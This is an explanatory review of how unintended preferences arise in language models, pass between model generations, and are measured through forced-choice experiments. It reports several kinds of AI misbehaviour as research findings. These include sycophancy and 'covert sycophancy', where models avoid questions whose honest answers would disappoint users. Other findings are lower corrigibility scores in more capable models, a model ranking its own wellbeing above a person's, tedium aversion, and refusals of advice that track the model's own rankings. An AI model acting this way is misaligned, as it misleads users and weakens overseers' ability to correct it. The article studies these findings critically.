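# Unintended preferences in language models and whether they grow from one model generation to the next

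## What counts as an unintended preference, and how one model shapes the next

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it in several stages to act as an assistant, and the resulting assistant has likes, dislikes and verbal habits that nobody intended. Some models flatter their users, while others favour certain subjects or keep using the same metaphors. These habits matter more now that developers train new models partly on older models' text and judgements, because a habit that arose by accident in one model can pass to the next.

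A model might choose philosophical questions over practical ones nine times in ten, though nobody asked for this preference. If its developer then trains a successor on a million of the model's answers, the successor may favour philosophy more strongly, about equally, or less. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for tendencies such as sycophancy, which is agreement with users at the expense of the truth. A developer who releases several models a year needs to know what happens over a long series, because a small increase repeated at every release can add up to a large one.

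### Preferences, traits and intentions

A preference is a stable disposition to choose or favour one kind of thing over another, whatever causes it. A single odd choice doesn't count unless the model repeats it across many trials. The term describes behaviour and does not imply feeling. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 models, uses it in the same way and takes no position on whether models have experiences. Trait is a wider term for any measurable tendency in behaviour, including beliefs, tones and turns of phrase. One example is pessimism about the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, which Roe and colleagues deliberately planted in some of their models.

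A model's stated preference is what it says it would choose. Its revealed preference is what it chooses when it must act on the choice, for instance by doing the task it picked. Either may depend on the persona, the character the model plays in a conversation. The default persona is a helpful assistant, but a user or developer can ask for another.

An unintended preference is one that the developer neither specified nor meant to reward. Refusing to help with a crime doesn't count, because developers train for it on purpose. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its models with all their training data, documents this kind of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.25 million training examples for the larger of the institute's reasoning models, and roughly 86,000 of them come from three safety datasets.

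Flattery, by contrast, is unintended but explicable, because a known training objective plausibly leads to it. Developers don't set out to build flattering models, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that was excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues examined human ratings from the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. A model that learns to please such raters learns to agree with users. However, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), it is often unclear whether flattery is strengthened by the learned scores, the algorithm that optimises against them, or both.

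Some preferences have no known path of this kind. Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all the models preferred questions that invite reflection on abstract topics to requests for practical help, such as fixing a computer, even though many had been trained heavily on coding. This is an emergent preference, meaning an unintended preference that the known training objectives do not readily explain.

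People call a preference "emergent" when they don't know what in the training caused it, so the label can stop applying when they learn more. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models from before assistant training, so they could not test whether the liking for reflection was already there. That liking may have an ordinary cause in a place nobody has looked. People would have called the taste for goblins and gremlins emergent before OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced it to a reward signal.

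### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token that actually came next. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the real text. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, read about 5.5 trillion tokens in this way. What results is a base model: it continues any text plausibly but does not yet behave as an assistant. The boundary is less clean than the name suggests. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues trained on a further, smaller mix that deliberately included instructions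 and worked reasoning, so their base model had already met text in an assistant's manner.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of loss but changes the text to example responses to prompts, which the model learns to imitate. If the examples share a tone or an opening phrase, the model learns to imitate that too.

Imitation needs a finished example for every prompt, and it is often easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. A common assumption links the scores to the comparisons:

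$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the score. A one-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, and equal scores correspond to winning half. The reward model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices, so if raters slightly favour confident or agreeable answers, those answers will score slightly higher.

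Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant towards high scores. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues adapted, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and training weights each response by its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. With scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.65, so training makes the first response more likely (+0.15) and each of the others slightly less likely (−0.05). A small but consistent bias in the scorer therefore keeps pushing the model in the same direction. When the scores come from human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but Ettinger and colleagues dropped it to allow freer updates. They needed no subjective scoring for mathematics and code, because a program could check the answer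 or run tests.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs of responses directly. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives probabilities under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives them under a fixed reference copy, and a larger $\beta$ holds the two closer together. The loss falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one, relative to the copy. Any difference between the two responses can supply the gain, including differences in style that had nothing to do with why one of them won. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

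### Routes from an earlier model to a later one

A generation is one model in a series in which later models learn partly from the outputs or judgements of earlier ones. The models in a series can come from different developers. For example, the Allen Institute made Olmo 3, but models from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek wrote or scored much of its post-training data.

The least deliberate route is the web. People publish text that models wrote, crawlers collect it, and developers pretrain on the crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and is corrected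 for the errors of the AI-text detectors. It counts pages rather than words, and developers filter the crawl before training on it, which could change the share considerably. The estimate is 11.6% for pages on the most heavily linked domains and 27.5% for those on the least linked, so a developer who favours heavily linked sites takes in less AI text than the average suggests.

Developers also generate training text on purpose. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student. This practice now extends to pretraining. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the firm DatologyAI produced over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text while preparing data for the Trinity models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens. Most of the synthetic text consists of web documents rephrased by a model. The model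 keeps the original author's facts but supplies the wording and tone, where many traits show.

The dependence can be even closer in SFT. Ettinger and colleagues took their reasoning examples largely from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 also wrote the replies in the safety examples, though the developers chose the prompts. They screened the examples to remove mentions of other developers, excessive repetition and Chinese political values, among other things. This screening catches traits that someone thought to look for, but it offers little protection against subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from a teacher model to a student model through data whose content has no visible connection to the trait.

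An earlier model can also shape a later one without writing any of its training text, by scoring or ranking responses. During reinforcement learning on open-ended chat, Olmo 3 wrote the answers and Qwen3 32B gave each a score between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer. If the judge gives a certain style higher scores, the student can acquire that style from the scores alone. The DPO data for Olmo 3's reasoning models used text from earlier models and ranked it by which model wrote it. For each prompt, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The pairs were meant to improve reasoning, and they did, even though directly imitating Qwen3 32B's reasoning had made the model worse. But the pairs can also teach the model any other trait that consistently distinguishes the larger Qwen model's responses from the smaller one's.

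Finally, a developer may keep training the same weights. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, for example, is Olmo 3 Think 32B with its reinforcement learning extended from 750 steps to 2,300. The new model starts out as the old one, so a trait can carry over without being passed on through text. If the developer restarts instead, each generation begins from the same initial weights, and only data or judgements pass forward. In chain experiments by Roe and colleagues, a trait grew reliably only under repeated DPO on continuing weights.

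### Transfer and compounding

Transfer means that a trait of an earlier model appears in a later one. Maintenance means that the trait's strength stays level over the generations, decay means that it weakens, and amplification means that it grows. Compounding is amplification that continues over several generations because each starts from the raised level of the last.

The invented scores below run from 0 to 100. A model with no ancestor that had the trait would score 5.

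| Outcome | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decay | 40 | 29 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Maintenance | 40 | 42 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| Amplification without compounding | 40 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 56 |
| Compounding | 40 | 48 | 58 | 69 | 83 |

Transfer occurs in every row except the top one, including the row that shows decay. The second-generation score of 29 in that row is far above 5, so the trait has passed on, even though the series is falling back toward the ordinary level. An experiment with one teacher and one student can show transfer, and even a rise, but it stops at the second column. In that column, the compounding series (48) looks less alarming than the one that rises once and then stays level (55).

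Longer series still need a rule for reading noisy scores. Roe and colleagues write $s(M_j)$ for the score of the model after $j$ rounds of retraining and compare it with the first model that has the trait, $M_{\text{seed}}$:

$$\Delta_j = s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}}).$$

They count a run as amplification if $\Delta_j$ reaches at least 15 points on their 100-point scale in the fourth round or later, a threshold they set to stay above the noise of their automated scoring. The fourth round corresponds to generation 5 in the table. The compounding series meets the threshold with a gain of 43 points, and the series that jumped once meets it with 16. The rule therefore detects that a trait ended up higher, but telling whether it was still climbing requires the whole curve.

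A trait can increase steadily across model generations even if no model learned it from its predecessor. For example, if a developer gives human ratings more weight at every release and the raters like flattery, the flattery score can rise from 40 to 83 for that reason alone. To test for this, the developer could train the successor again, starting from weights that never had the trait, leaving out the predecessor's text and judgements and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. If the score rises just as far, the predecessor was not the cause.

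## Measuring preferences by asking models to choose

Developers need a way to measure a preference in one model before they can tell whether it has grown in the next. Asking a model directly works poorly, because it may answer that it has no favourites and still favour one option whenever it has to choose. Researchers therefore give a model many pairs of options and look for a pattern in its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that the models had developed coherent value systems that nobody had designed. Later researchers have used the method and disputed parts of the conclusion.

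### From pairs of choices to a utility

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are personal, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are world events, such as an asteroid strike, and a few concern AI, such as Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter. These are stated preferences, because the model doesn't receive the outcome it picks. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had models choose between questions to answer.

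A model can answer the same question differently each time, so Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers for each pair, ten with each outcome listed first. If the model picks the kayak in 16 of the 20, they record a probability of 0.8. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers asked about 8,965 of them, roughly 7%. They started with a few random pairs, made a rough estimate of the ranking, and then kept adding pairs that looked close to a tie and involved outcomes the model had seldom compared. The results form a graph in which each outcome is a point and each compared pair is joined by a line labeled with the probability. Two outcomes that the model never compared directly are still connected through others.

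The next step turns this network into a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. Because the answers vary, the researchers gave each outcome a range of values in the form of a bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The approach goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats each comparison as if the model drew one value for each outcome and picked the larger, which gives

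$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$. Suppose that $x$ has a mean of 1.0, $y$ has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(0.6)$, about 0.73. If both variances were 0.1, the probability would be about 0.91.

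A computer search adjusts all 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. The researchers then tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of these pairs. For a simulated model that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%.

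The formula uses only the differences between means, so adding 10 to every mean would not change any prediction. The method can therefore show that one outcome ranks above another, but its scale has no natural zero, so saying that one outcome is "twice as valuable" as another requires a further assumption.

### Cycles and position bias

A model's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, it also prefers $x$ to $z$. A model that preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak would have a preference cycle. No set of means could reproduce those three choices, because the kayak's mean would have to be higher than itself.

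Mazeika and colleagues drew random triples of outcomes and measured how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest. For GPT-4o it was about 2.5%, against about 33% for the simulated random answers. The low rates rule out guessing, but they partly reflect the choice of outcomes. Models prefer nearly everything else on the list to an asteroid strike, so a triple that contains it will seldom form a cycle. Outcomes of similar value would be a harder test of transitivity.

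Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears or which letter it has. The usual remedy is to average over both orders. If a model always answers "A", it picks $x$ ten times when $x$ comes first and $y$ ten times when $y$ comes first, and this even split makes it look indifferent between the two outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks the same letter in both orders is usually indifferent between the options, and that it uses the fixed letter to express a tie when the prompt doesn't allow one. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000, so the fixed letter appeared where a tie would be expected. They also found that averaging over the two orders improved the fit of the utilities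 across many models. This is weaker evidence of indifference, because averaging would also help if a model had failed to engage with some questions. Recording those pairs as ties would stop them from pulling the utilities in a wrong direction.

A model's habit of answering with the same letter can also hide a preference. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) asked nine models to answer 18 dilemmas, many about the workplace, 40 times each. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times even though the researchers swapped the options halfway through, so it chose each option equally often. When they used the model through a subscription command-line tool, it mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. This fell to 39% through the plain programming interface and to 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed even more.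 On a scale from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (a unanimous choice on every dilemma), it scored 0.06 through a restricted client and 0.63 with reasoning.

Won and colleagues do not treat the answers given with reasoning as the models' true values, and they did not re-examine the data of Mazeika and colleagues. But the earlier study also required a single-letter answer with no room to reason, so some of its ties may reflect position bias rather than indifference. If a successor has less position bias than its predecessor, its recorded preferences will move away from 50% even if nothing else about it has changed, and a developer could mistake this for amplification.

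### What the 23 models chose

Mazeika and colleagues used the same procedure on all 23 models, 18 of which had open weights, and ranked them by capability, measured by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models gave more decisive answers, and a single utility function predicted those answers better. GPT-4o's average confidence, the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome, was 90.3%. The random answers reached 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random choices rarely split evenly.

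The utilities themselves also became more similar between models as capability rose, even when the models came from different developers. Most of the models had similar utilities for 150 US policy proposals. Part of the rise in similarity could come from the method measuring larger models more accurately. If two small models had the same underlying ranking, but half the variation in each measured list of utilities was random, the lists would correlate at only 0.5. With a tenth of the variation random, they would correlate at 0.9.

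The finding that drew the boldest claims concerns how models trade lives against each other. Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of each good, for example the number of people saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of units of good $X$. The logarithm means that each doubling of $N$ adds the same amount of utility. An exchange rate is the quantity of one good whose utility equals that of a given quantity of another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's.

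The calculation makes these rates very sensitive to small changes in the model's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curves for Japan and the United States both have $a = 0.4$ and that the Japanese curve lies 0.92 higher. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about ten American lives ($e^{0.92/0.4}$). If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life in about 82% of trials. If it made that choice in 68% of trials instead, still favoring the Japanese life, the rate would drop from ten to about three.

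A model's assumptions about the world may also affect the result. The prompts present outcomes as observations and leave each model to fill in the background. Mazeika and colleagues note this limitation, giving the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured and so sees little value in learning that it has been. They report little distortion in practice. Still, if a model assumes that people in one country face greater danger than people in another, its choices could reflect that belief as well as any view about the worth of their lives.

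The researchers also measured corrigibility, here meaning a model's willingness to have its values changed. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and described a future in which its preference between them had reversed. The further apart the two outcomes are in utility, the more severe the reversal. The corrigibility score is the correlation between the severity of a reversal and the utility the model gives it, so a low score means that the model ranks severe reversals below mild ones. More capable models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.64 between capability and corrigibility score.

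Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. Measurement noise could also partly explain the result. If a small model's utilities are mostly noise, its score will be near zero whatever its attitude to change. A model that firmly ranks saving a child above receiving a mug will probably give a low rank to a future in which it prefers the mug.

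### Pretraining as a suspected cause

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converge because developers pretrain on overlapping collections of text, but they did not test this by changing the pretraining data. The hypothesis would fit with another of their results, that GPT-4o discounts delayed payments hyperbolically, as people tend to. Its discount rate is high for short delays and lower for longer ones. A model could pick up this pattern from human writing.

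The models they studied, however, were chat models that had already been through assistant training. Developers' assistant training also overlaps, because they reward similar qualities and some train on text from the same earlier models. Comparing finished chat models cannot separate the effects of assistant training from those of pretraining. To separate them, researchers would have to compare each model before and after assistant training, or pretrain otherwise identical models on different text.

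The study includes one direct intervention, though at a later stage. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model play people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then used supervised finetuning to train Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Finetuning can change a model's stated preferences, but this doesn't show how the original preferences arose.

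### Whether the magnitudes hold together

An exchange rate requires consistent distances between outcomes as well as a consistent order. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with dollar amounts. The researchers gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, the model had to state the most that the person would pay for an item. In the second, it was given two items with prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change before the person was indifferent between them.

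Suppose two flights each cost $250, and a model answers that someone would pay at most $300 for flight A and $380 for flight B. Flight B is then the better deal by $80, so the model should answer that flight B's price could rise by $80 before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers $40, no pair of dollar values fits all three answers, because flight B would have to be worth both $80 more and $40 more than flight A.

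Ford and colleagues asked each of their 300 questions 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from chance variation. They then searched for the dollar values that came closest to reproducing a model's average answers, letting each item take any value. Five of the six models failed this test in all nine combinations of product type and user description, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Even with the best-fitting values, the error averaged 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, a model's answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

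This is indirect evidence about the exchange rates, because the models estimated what somebody else would pay and answered with numbers, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose. The test also assumes that each extra dollar of price lowers an offer's value by one dollar. People judge prices inconsistently too, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The study weakens the inference from a model's ranking to an exchange rate such as ten lives for one, because a model can rank options consistently without being consistent about how much better one is than another. It does not refute the finding that a model's choices can be put in order.

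### The same choice inside a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested the exchange rates more directly by repeating the choices within ordinary writing tasks. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 50 outcomes, both as a bare question and as a decision made while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. The models could reason briefly before answering, but the researchers found the same broad patterns when they repeated the experiment with immediate one-letter answers.

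The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes changed little from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. This is largely because the outcomes include nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, whose positions don't change with the setting. The order was less stable among outcomes on a single subject. For outcomes about human lives in seven regions of the world, the correlation between the two most different tasks averaged 0.71 across the five models and was 0.42 for the Qwen model.

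| Model | Outcomes whose rank changed between at least two tasks | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68× |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.47× |

The last column compares the highest and lowest exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues found for the same pair of outcomes across the five settings. For human lives measured against money, the median change was a factor of 1.89. Some changes would alter the conclusion of a safety test. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three settings.

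These factors can't be used directly as an error margin for the ten-to-one figure. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared quantities along fitted curves. A ratio of utilities becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains some of the largest changes. The highest of five noisy estimates will also exceed the lowest even if the task makes no difference. Averaging over pairs of settings, instead of comparing the two extremes, gives a typical change of 1.55 times.

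Their companion experiment, in which models compared 15 countries on qualities such as culture and "vibes", gives better evidence that the shifts are not just noise. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a statistically significant shift in 37% of the comparisons between settings, while rewording the question did so in 10% and changing the randomness of the model's sampling in 5%. The direction of the shifts was also the same in all five models, which favoured countries of the Global North more than usual when they answered the bare question and countries of the Global South more than usual when they wrote the video script. The bare question therefore also affects the answer, although researchers tend to treat it as neutral.

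These shifts may occur because a model writing a video script chooses what it expects the speaker to say, while keeping a preference of its own that the script does not reveal. Or the model may have no preference beyond those each setting brings out. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open. Either way, a developer comparing two generations has to give both models the same choices in the same settings, and a change found in one setting may not appear in another.

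### Consistent answers without a value behind them

A model's ranking of outcomes can be entirely consistent and still be an artefact of the wording of their descriptions. For example, if a model always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would predict them almost perfectly. Swapping the two options or changing their labels would not change its choices.

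To test whether the rankings depend on superficial features of the text, Mazeika and colleagues asked the questions in seven languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, relabeled the options, and inserted the questions into long software-engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained closely correlated across these versions, which is good evidence that the rankings do not depend on such features. However, the logs only lengthened the prompt and, unlike a writing task, gave the model no reason to answer differently.

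A model could pass all of these checks by following a less obvious rule, such as picking whichever outcome most readers would regard as better news. This rule works in any language and yields few cycles, and the model could follow it without any tendency to bring the outcomes about. Coherence shows that some stable rule connects the answers, but that rule may not affect what the model does outside the questionnaire. Tests of behaviour have so far given mixed results. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that consistent preferences predicted the advice models gave but did not reliably predict how well they performed tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that offering models outcomes they ranked highly did not improve their work.

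## Whether models act on their preferences

Researchers have tested whether preferences affect behaviour by making models carry out the tasks they pick, by comparing their rankings with the advice they give, and by offering them favoured outcomes in return for good work.

### Making models do the task they pick

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging in capability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model saw two options, wrote the letter of its choice on the first line and then began that task. The researchers count these choices as revealed preferences because the model has to work on the task it picks. The stakes are modest, since that work is the only consequence.

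Their experiment on tedium offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with the longer one exactly twice the length. A model might have to choose between converting 40 temperatures to Celsius and converting 80. Sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals were the other tedious tasks. The creative ones were crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. A model that simply wanted less work would pick the shorter version of everything, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of output. For each model and task they fitted the curve

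$$P(\text{shorter}) = \sigma(a + b \log_2 T),$$

where $T$ is the average number of tokens the model produced for the shorter version. They averaged each curve over the model's usual range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. A model that took the shorter version in 80% of tedious choices and 55% of creative ones would have a gap of 0.25.

Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap tended to grow with capability. The correlation between gap and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason, which could be chance (p = 0.10). Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as an aversion to tedium, and the comparison with creative tasks does show that length alone does not explain it. But all three tedious tasks have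 right answers, unlike the creative ones. A list of 80 conversions offers more chances of a mistake than a list of 40, so a model that had learned to avoid errors could produce the same pattern.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 that they called "leisure" questions. They let the models write about anything they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that each text could answer, such as what is so special about fungi. Each model chose between the questions in 900 pairs. Nearly all of the 20 models ranked the leisure questions first, followed by explanations of concepts and troubleshooting, and all 20 ranked requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements low.

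The researchers report the strength of these preferences in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess ratings. The gap between two scores gives the probability of a choice:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_a - E_b)/400}}.$$

A gap of 0 means an even split and a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one. The best-liked and least-liked categories were typically more than 600 points apart, which corresponds to choosing the favourite about 97% of the time.

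The leisure result is partly circular, because the questions come from what models write when left alone. It still shows that two ways of measuring a preference agree. The leisure questions were also the only ones written by a model, so their wording could explain some of their appeal. Wang and colleagues told that model to imitate casual human style, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

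To find out which properties of a question matter, they enlarged the set to 514 questions and had all 20 models label each one on 15 features. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The last column below shows their estimates as probabilities, converted with the formula above.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen over a question that lacks it |
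|---|---|---|
| A response could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that a response does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Developers train models to be helpful and to avoid harm, so two of these effects are unsurprising. The avoidance of unwelcome truths is harder to reconcile with training for honesty. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, because the model avoids questions where an honest answer would disappoint the user instead of openly flattering them. They conjecture that training against open flattery may have led to this less visible form. The experiment recorded which questions models picked, not whether their answers were honest. Outside such an experiment, a model can seldom choose an easier question over an awkward one.

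These estimates also depend on labels that the models supplied. Wang and colleagues used each model's own labels, and a model that tends to avoid a question may also be more likely to label it uncomfortable. When they used the majority label of all 20 models instead, the same features still ranked highest and lowest, but individual effects changed considerably, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.64.

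In the last of the forced choices, the models chose between 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. They tended to favour professional, scientific and technical services and to avoid real estate, retail and finance. To save money, the researchers stopped each response after 300 tokens without telling the model beforehand, so the models began the tasks but did not finish them. The models agreed with each other less here than on the questions. The median correlation between their rankings was 0.53 for economic sectors, compared with 0.79 for question categories.

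Position bias was severe in some models. On the GDPval work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by 964 Elo points, or odds of about 257 to one. Wang and colleagues estimated this bias separately and removed it from the scores, but it still affects their measure of coherence, which is the rate at which preferences form cycles. Across all 20 models, cycles became rarer as capability rose, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with a strong position bias, this trend weakened somewhat for the questions and shrank to a correlation of −0.25 for the work tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 models.

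### What models do with free time

Forced choices show only how a model ranks the options that researchers thought to include. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked each model for 20 pieces of writing on any topic, in any form. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 pieces as contemplative. The next most common label, whimsical, applied to 19. Memory was the most common theme, followed by attention, and silence and stillness were also popular. Very little of the writing was informational or instructive, although most of what these models write for users is.

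The models' choices varied more when they had tools. The researchers gave each model a computer with web access, told it that it had some free time, and let it act for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The contemplative essays may therefore reflect what models have learned about the usual response to an open invitation to write, more than a general interest in contemplation.

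Anthropic reports related observations about its own models in system cards, the documents that accompany a release and describe how the company tested the model. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos all report tests in which the model chooses between tasks. The tests cover how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it gives the model. Because they include only Claude models, they cannot show whether a preference is particular to one developer. Their advantage is that Anthropic has now reported such choices for several releases.

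The Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025 also describes conversations between copies of the model that drifted into spiritual language. These resemble the contemplative essays, but they are weaker evidence of a preference than a choice between tasks, because neither copy is offered an alternative. Each copy also replies to the other's last message, so a slight lean towards solemn or grateful language can grow turn by turn until it is stronger than either copy would have produced in a single reply. This happens within one conversation and does not change the model's weights, so it is not a case of a trait growing from one generation to the next.

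### Advice, refusals and the quality of work

Choosing a task is still close to answering a questionnaire. Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for effects of preferences on behaviour that users would encounter. They asked five unnamed models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations in pairs, with minimal reasoning. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and this ranking correlated at 0.91 or higher with the one from the pairwise comparisons. The researchers then started new conversations so that earlier answers could not influence the model.

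In one test, the model had to advise a user which of two entities to support. Its advice closely matched its own ranking of the entities, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Some of this agreement is expected, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both from a single judgement about which entity does more good. The result still matters to users, who aren't told that the advice reflects a stable ranking.

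The models sometimes declined to give advice, and they did so more often for entities they ranked low. Slama and colleagues repeated each request until they got a valid answer and counted the attempts. In all five models, the count rose as preference fell, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on their favourite entities, they nearly always said that a donation was the user's personal decision. For their least favourite entities, they gave that reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals and appealed to neutrality more often.

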